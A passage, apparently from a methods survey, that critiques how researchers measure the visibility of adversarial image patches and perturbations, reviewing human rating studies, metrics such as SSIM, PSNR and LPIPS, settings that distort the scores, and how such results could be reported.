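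Every pair contained exactly one altered image, so the test cannot show how often participants would have called an image adversarial when both were clean. The share of IAP answers that named the clean image as adversarial would help show whether participants were guessing. If that share was also about 4%, the correct answers could be lucky guesses, while a smaller share would suggest that some participants saw a difference.

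The MPGD pairs may have influenced the answers to the IAP pairs. Someone who has just seen several obviously grainy patches may look for grain and accept a picture without it as clean. Dutta and Zhang suggest the opposite effect, attributing the few "both look adversarial" answers for IAP to suspicion that built up over the test. Showing IAP to one group and MPGD to another would prevent answers about one attack from influencing answers about the other.

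Expert participants probably make the test harder for a patch to pass, because they know what adversarial noise looks like and were searching for it. Their knowledge may help them more with MPGD, which produces a familiar kind of noise, than with IAP, which changes the brightness of existing texture. A photographer or retoucher might notice IAP's changes more easily. Without a sample of people from outside the field, the size and even the direction of the difference between experts and other observers are uncertain.

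The small number of images matters more than the small number of participants. If all 280 answers were independent, the 95% interval around 4.2% would run from about 2.5% to 7%. But each participant judged only ten pairs. If everyone saw the same ten, the average could come from one patch that 12 of the 28 participants found and nine that nobody found. The user test would then be weak evidence of how often the attack produces a visible patch.

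The large difference between the attacks still stands. The MPGD result shows that participants could recognise altered images and were willing to say so, but they almost never did for IAP. The test supports the claim that IAP's patches rarely look suspicious enough for an alert observer to name the altered image, even with the original beside it. It does not establish that the two images are indistinguishable. A forced-choice test with 280 answers could come closer, because an accuracy near 50% would rule out a true average above about 56%, again assuming independent answers.

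### Ratings of adversarial noise

*Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, contains the largest set of human ratings of adversarial images. The team used twelve attacks on 400 photographs to produce 10,586 pairs of clean and altered images. Sixty observers rated the pairs, and each pair received at least 15 ratings. About two-fifths of the observers had no background in adversarial attacks. The observers worked in a laboratory with identical monitors and sat about four times the image's height from the screen.

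The observers always saw the clean image on the left and the altered one on the right. They first decided within five seconds whether they could see a difference. If they could, they gave a score between 0 and 80, from "very annoying" to "perceptible, but not annoying". If they could not, they opened a grey map of the differences and amplified it to look for the change. A change that appeared at 5 times amplification scored 80, one that needed 20 times scored 95, and one that was still invisible at 20 times scored 100.

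The table shows how closely several measures match the average ratings. Linear correlation is highest when the points lie on a straight line, while rank correlation depends only on their order. The table gives absolute values, so a measure on which higher scores are worse can still have a high correlation. AHIQ is a learned quality measure, and Liu and colleagues developed A2SM for these data.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
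|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| L2 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.698 | 0.853 |
| AHIQ, original weights | 0.453 | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on these ratings | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| A2SM | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Many attacks limit L∞ to keep their changes hidden, but it predicts the ratings much worse than SSIM or PSNR does. PSNR and L2 have the same rank correlation with the ratings because, for images of equal size, both depend only on the total squared error. Liu and colleagues did not test SRE, but it would probably do about as well, since it depends on the same error apart from an adjustment for brightness. Their text mentions LPIPS with its original weights, but the table of results for these data has no row for it.

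PSNR's lead over SSIM reverses what Wang and colleagues found for compressed photographs. The rating method may explain part of this reversal. At the top of the scale, observers judged an amplified map of pixel differences instead of the picture, so texture could not hide the changes. Such a score depends mainly on the size of the error, which PSNR measures. Liu and colleagues report that existing measures also had difficulty with easily visible changes, which observers rated without the map.

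Even so, PSNR ranks some pairs of images in the opposite order from human observers. One image altered by FGSM, a simple attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount, had a PSNR of 28.4 dB and an average rating of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another image, altered partly by moving pixels, had a lower PSNR of 27.4 dB but a better rating of 0.58.

The averages may rest on fewer ratings than the design suggests. Liu and colleagues report removing as outliers all scores further from the mean than 1.96σ/√15, where σ is the standard deviation of the 15 scores. This is the usual margin of error for an average, which is much narrower than the spread of individual scores. It equals about half a standard deviation, so with normally distributed scores the rule would remove about 60% of them and leave around six. The program may have used a different rule, but if it used this one, the remaining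 scores greatly understate how much the observers disagreed.

Learned measures do much better than the others only after being retrained on ratings of the same twelve attacks. AHIQ with its original weights does worse than plain pixel error. When Liu and colleagues trained A2SM on TID2013, a dataset of ordinary distortions, its correlations with the adversarial ratings were 0.873 and 0.875, slightly below those of PSNR. These results suggest caution about using any learned measure, including LPIPS, on a new type of patch.

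A2SM can also score visibly altered pictures too highly. Liu and colleagues took pictures that FGSM had already altered and added a second, much fainter change designed to raise the predicted score. When the first change was 0.02 of the full range, the score rose by 0.197 on average, about one category on the scale. They therefore recommend A2SM for judging finished images but not for designing attacks.

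Most of the twelve attacks spread their changes over the whole picture. Liu and colleagues warn that their scale may not suit changes concentrated in one region, so applying its results to patches requires extrapolation. Asking observers to rate IAP and MPGD patches on the same scale, without the amplified map, would show whether SSIM or PSNR better predicts how visible a patch is.

### Judging an image without its original

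Other studies show people only the altered image. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 people on Mechanical Turk whether images looked "natural and realistic". They said yes for 19.0% of the images with a conspicuous patch and for 77.3% of the images altered by PGD, which spreads faint noise over the whole picture. For the paper's own attack, which disguises large changes as natural styles, the figure was 80.7%.

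The PGD images apparently had the same 16/255 limit as MPGD, whose patches Dutta and Zhang's participants found 94.5% of the time. The images, observers and areas of noise were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they show how much the question asked can matter, since noise that experts find almost every time with the original in view may look natural to most people without it.

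People do not call every real photograph natural, so a figure such as 80.7% needs a baseline from unaltered pictures. The disguised images and the PGD images differ by only 3.4 percentage points, and each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. The data support the paper's conclusion that the disguised images are about as inconspicuous as PGD's, but do not show that they are clearly better.

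Studies of disguised patches usually ask people to score or rank the patches themselves. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) ran two surveys of 30 people each and says that no suitable measure of naturalness exists. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) collected votes from 40 people, and *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) had 114 people rank images in groups of three. All three papers report that their patches looked more natural than earlier ones. Some participants in *Diffusion to Confusion* ranked the generated patches above real images.

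*AdvART* (2023) chose its participants more carefully, recruiting 20 people aged 19 to 59 who had no previous contact with the subject. But they too scored naturalness from 0 to 100%, and such scores depend on the other images in the survey. An oddly coloured picture of a dog may score higher beside a patch of random-looking blotches than beside a photograph of a dog. The scores also measure how natural the patch looks as a picture, not whether anyone would notice it on a coat or a wall.

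In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise this case-by-case approach as a source of errors, bias and inconsistency. They collected ratings and eye movements from people looking at attacks in driving scenes, and trained a network to predict the ratings. The network also learned to focus on the places where people looked. Such a measure assesses naturalness directly, which full-reference measures such as SSIM and LPIPS cannot.

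*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) presents an attack that makes traffic signs look worn or damaged. As the attack became stronger, SSIM fell, although a more damaged sign can still look like a real one. Thirty-two people rated how natural the results of four methods looked, without knowing which method had produced them, and a statistical test found clear differences between the methods' ratings. Such tests leave a common gap because they can show that some methods look more natural than others, but not that the worn signs look as natural as real ones.

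To support a claim of equality, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would accept. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) applies this to unrestricted adversarial images, which an attacker changes without a limit on pixel differences, for example by recolouring a wall. It defines an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of how modified the altered and unaltered images look differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, set to 0.2 on the paper's rating scale. If unaltered photographs averaged 1.0, the altered ones would have to average between 0.8 and 1.2.

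Fazlija and colleagues collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people who had passed tests for colour blindness and for understanding the task. The images included 3,000 real photographs and 7,000 adversarial images. Of the six attacks tested, three changed colours and three used diffusion models, a type of image generator. None met the standard for imperceptibility. Earlier papers on unrestricted attacks had often relied on automatic measures alone or had not assessed image quality.

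The real photographs provide the baseline that Dutta and Zhang's test lacks. They also account for the blurred, badly lit and otherwise odd pictures in ImageNet that people may take for altered ones. But the definition compares averages over many images, so an attack could pass even if a few of its images were obviously altered. With about three ratings per image, the data are better suited to judging an attack as a whole than to judging any one picture.

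Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, as a cheaper substitute for human observers. It consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks. They recommend it only for preliminary screening, because people may still notice alterations that GPT-4o misses.

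## What a given score does and does not mean

A published score depends on the software settings as well as the two images. Entering the wrong range of pixel values can change an SSIM of 0.40 to 0.07 or 1.00 for the same pair. Even when the settings are known, none of the five measures has a fixed score that separates visible changes from invisible ones.

### Settings that change SSIM

SSIM's two constants, C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², depend on L, the difference between the highest and lowest possible pixel values. Image files usually store values from 0 to 255, but many programs rescale them to run from 0 to 1. If L does not match the scale in use, the constants are far too large or too small.

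The table uses the nearly flat window from the earlier example, with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 10.

| Setting | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Values 0–255, L = 255 (correct) | 0.40 |
| Values 0–255, L = 1 | 0.07 |
| Values 0–1, L = 2 | 0.71 |
| Values 0–1, L = 255 | 1.00 |
| Correct range, colours converted to grey first | 0.60 |
| Correct range, each 2 × 2 block averaged first | 0.73 |

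If pixel values range from 0 to 1 but L is set to 255, C₂ is 58.5 while no variance can exceed 0.25, so the constants dominate the score. Even a patch of random black and white pixels would have a local SSIM of about 0.99. Dutta and Zhang cannot have made this mistake, because their conspicuous patches score 0.01 or less on ImageNet. Researchers can check for it by scoring a pattern unrelated to the original.

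The grey row assumes that the noise differs between colour channels, so mixing them partly cancels it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) computes SSIM on each colour channel, while Wang and colleagues convert colour pictures to grey for the results on their web page. Noise that differs between channels would tend to score better after conversion to grey.

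The last row assumes a texture coarse enough to survive the averaging. Wang and colleagues' rule for shrinking larger images sets the factor at

F = max(1, round(N/256))

where N is the image's height or width in pixels. The factor is still 1 at 383 pixels but jumps to 2 at 384. Their page offers one program that applies the rule and another that does not, so a paper that cites "the authors' code" has not settled the matter.

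The rule can also treat the whole image and a crop of the patch differently. In a 512-pixel image, a square patch covering 14% of the area is about 192 pixels wide. The rule would halve the width and height of the whole image but leave the crop at full size, so only the global score would benefit from the smoothing. Computing one SSIM map for the whole image and averaging it over the patch avoids this.

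The choice of window affects SSIM most near edges. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 10 covers a flat surface of value 50, and a surface of value 150 begins four columns to the right of the pixel being scored. A 7 × 7 window contains only the flat surface and gives an SSIM of 0.37. An 11 × 11 window with equal weights includes two columns of the brighter surface, so the edge adds variance as texture would, and the score is 0.97. The standard 11 × 11 window, which weights the centre most heavily, gives 0.70.

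### Settings that change LPIPS and CLIPScore

An LPIPS score depends on the range of the pixel values as well as the network. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report using the AlexNet version with pixel values from −1 to 1. If a program designed for this range receives values from 0 to 1 instead, its input has half the contrast and nothing darker than mid-grey, which changes the features and therefore the distance.

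For CLIPScore, the main choices are the CLIP model and the resizing method. Enlarging every crop to 224 × 224 pixels magnifies an 84 × 84 crop 2.7 times, but the 32 × 32 crop of a 2% patch seven times. Part of the rise in local CLIPScore in Dutta and Zhang's experiment on patch size could therefore come from magnifying the larger patches less. Scoring crops of one fixed size around every patch would test this.

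Dutta and Zhang's paper and supplement omit the SSIM settings, the LPIPS network, the CLIP model and the resizing method. Their comparison of five attacks can still be valid if the same program scored all five, but comparing their scores with another paper's is much less reliable.

Published results for noise over whole images show how large the problem can be. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents 216,000 attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. The table lists its scores alongside those from three other studies.

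| Study | Limit on each change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demchenko and colleagues, two kinds of noise | 3/255 | 0.96 | 0.24 and 0.38 |
| Ye and colleagues, five methods | 4/255 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Ye and colleagues, five methods | 16/255 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.39–0.44 |

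SSIM falls fairly steadily as the noise limit rises, but LPIPS does not follow the limit consistently across studies. Noise limited to 3 levels in one study has the same LPIPS as noise limited to 16 levels in another. The studies use different pictures, picture sizes and noise patterns, and possibly different LPIPS settings, so the scores alone are not enough to separate these causes. An attack with an LPIPS of 0.10 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better hidden than one with 0.20 in another.

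### Cut-off values

Some authors nevertheless use fixed limits. In *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) propose a way to check whether two images are close without revealing either one. They want to show that an attacker must visibly damage an image to evade the check. Citing the LPIPS paper by Zhang and colleagues, they write that an altered image is generally similar to the original if its LPIPS is below 0.2, and that people can clearly perceive the difference above 0.3.

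The main text of that paper contains neither number, and its experiments were not designed to find such limits. The results of its comparison and detection tasks depend only on the order of the distances. Doubling every LPIPS value would turn a distance of 0.15 into 0.30 but leave both results unchanged. A single pair of limits is also unlikely to suit every version of LPIPS.

One could estimate a limit from the detection data, such as the distance at which half the participants answer "same". That limit would apply only to one version of LPIPS and to the small, briefly shown squares in that task. A limit for adversarial patches would require similar data on them.

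Asghar and colleagues found that a visibly damaged image can still score below their LPIPS limit for similar images. When they halved the brightness of a sample photograph, they judged the result visibly "quite bad", but its LPIPS was only 0.127. Across 1,000 photographs, LPIPS averaged 0.114 when they halved the brightness and 0.196 when they doubled it, both below the limit. They suggest that a lower LPIPS may be enough to indicate damage when brightness or contrast changes, which amounts to a different limit for each kind of change.

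Their results for noise suggest the opposite. FGSM at their setting of 0.1 had an average LPIPS of 0.56, which they call a significant perceptual loss. They also report the larger of the total brightening and the total darkening, which was 1.13% of the maximum. The two together were therefore at most 2.26%, or an average change of no more than 5.8 levels per colour value. Khanmohammadi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels and measured an average LPIPS of 0.067. The cut-offs would put these two attacks in opposite classes, although their pixel changes are similar in size. Neither study tested observers, so it is unclear which score is closer to what people would see.

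The 0.2 LPIPS limit fails badly on patches when applied to whole images. In Dutta and Zhang's ImageNet results, Google Patch has a global LPIPS of 0.15 to 0.19 for all four victim models, so an image with a conspicuous sticker on it would count as similar to the original.

Eddoubi and colleagues write that a lower LPIPS supports a claim of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility". They do not call the changes in their collection imperceptible, even at the lowest limit of 8/255. They are equally cautious about SSIM.

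Another weakness of cut-offs is that an average score can lie between two of them when most of the images' scores do not. At 16/255, the average LPIPS is 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about 38% of the images fall below 0.2 and 32% above 0.3, which leaves about 30% between the two cut-offs.

### Harmless edits as a yardstick

A more informative approach is to score a familiar, harmless edit with the same program on the same images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this for an attack on language models that read images. The attack changes how confident a model appears in its answer without changing the answer.

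| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95, nearly lossless | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| The attack, limited to 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attacked image's LPIPS distance from the original is about the same as the crop's and eleven times the JPEG's. But the attacked image is much closer to the original than the crop is when measured by SSIM. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the change is small, add that it is visible in some images on close inspection, and do not claim that it is invisible.

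Their caution is justified because the crop is a lenient baseline. Cropping and resizing shifts fine detail slightly, and both measures exaggerate small shifts that people hardly notice. The attack may therefore score similarly only because the measure overstates the effect of the crop. The SSIM of 0.696 is also almost the same as the 0.694 that Wang and colleagues report for a blurred portrait, although blurring damages a picture in a way that a tiny crop does not.

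The JPEG is a stricter comparison, but its distortion is of a different kind from adversarial noise. Adding a comparison with random noise that has the same total error as the attack would show whether the attack hides its changes better than chance would. Eddoubi and colleagues used random noise with the same pixel limit as the attack to show that detectors failed because of the attack rather than noise in general. The same control images could provide reference values for SSIM and LPIPS.

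For patches, the harmless edit used for comparison must cover the same area as the patch. If it covers the whole image, the comparison favours the patch, because the unchanged pixels around the patch dilute its effect on the global score. For example, a pattern unrelated to the original has a global SSIM of about 0.98 when it covers 2% of the picture, which is better than the 0.967 for the nearly lossless JPEG. Pasting only the patch-sized square from the JPEG copy into the clean image makes the comparison fair.

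### Worst cases and failed attacks

An average score can hide the images in which the change is obvious, and an attacker may need only one image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested four models on three collections of questions. The average LPIPS for each of the twelve combinations was between 0.051 and 0.080, but the highest value in each was between 0.226 and 0.385. The lowest SSIM of any image was 0.666.

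An average also depends on which images it includes. In the same study, 6.1% of 120,000 attacked images were identical to their originals, mostly because rounding the pixel values erased tiny changes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left these images out when they averaged the size of the pixel changes. If an average LPIPS of 0.067 included the same share of identical images, leaving them out would raise it to 0.071. The effect would be much larger for an attack that often fails and leaves the image unchanged.

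Dutta and Zhang do not say how they scored failed attacks, but their results are fairly strong evidence that they did not score each one as an unaltered image, which would have an SSIM of 1. With ResNet-50 as the victim, MPGD succeeded on 78.1%, 70.7% and 52.5% of face photographs for the three targets, while its local SSIM stayed between 0.61 and 0.62. If each failure had counted as 1, the successful patches would have averaged about 0.51 for the first target but only 0.26 for the last. The same attack with the same pixel limit is unlikely to vary that much.

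The reported scores may leave out failed attacks, or they may include altered images that did not fool the model. This could matter for the paper's own attack, which stops once the victim model is 90% confident in the wrong answer or after 1,000 steps. A failed attempt runs all 1,000 steps, and longer runs tend to lower local SSIM. Including failures could therefore make the patches score worse than the successful ones would alone.

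### A report for one patch

Suppose an attack places a 56 × 56 pixel patch in each of 1,000 photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, covering 6.25% of each image. The researchers score the patch alone, the whole image, and an 84 × 84 crop that leaves a margin of 14 pixels on every side of the patch. An 11 × 11 window that touches the patch can reach ten pixels beyond it, so the crop contains every such window. When the patch is near the border of a photograph, they shift the crop to keep it inside the picture.

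They also make two harmless edits to the same square. One replaces it with the same square from a nearly lossless JPEG, and the other adds random noise with the same total error as the patch. All the scores in this table are invented. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Change and area scored | SSIM, mean | SSIM, worst | LPIPS, mean | LPIPS, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, patch alone | 0.920 (0.05) | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.07) | 0.45 |
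| Patch, with margin | 0.959 (0.03) | 0.77 | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.28 |
| Patch, whole image | 0.994 (0.004) | 0.968 | 0.010 (0.006) | 0.05 |
| JPEG square, with margin | 0.984 (0.01) | 0.94 | 0.005 (0.004) | 0.02 |
| Random noise, with margin | 0.931 (0.05) | 0.70 | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.33 |

The text beside the table could read:

The patch covers 6.25% of each image. The attack succeeded on 900 of 1,000 photographs, and the table covers those 900. Including the altered images from the 100 failed attempts lowers the mean SSIM with margin from 0.959 to 0.953. For SSIM, we used an 11 × 11 Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, a value range of 0–255, the average of the three colour channels and no downsampling. We computed one SSIM map of the full image and averaged it over each area. For LPIPS, we used the AlexNet version with input values from −1 to 1 and ran it separately on each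 crop without resizing. The patch changes the picture more than the JPEG edit does, but less than random noise with the same total error. We print the ten worst images beside their originals. We did not test observers and do not claim that the patch is invisible.

If the researchers added CLIPScore, they would also have to name the CLIP model and say how they resized each crop. For SRE, they would have to give the formula, because the published values for conspicuous patches do not fit the usual one.

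The comparison with random noise would support the limited claim that the attack places or shapes its changes so that these two measures penalise them less. The worst images would still need attention. An SSIM of 0.77 with the margin included is well below the JPEG's worst score of 0.94, and a reader may spot the patch in that photograph at once.
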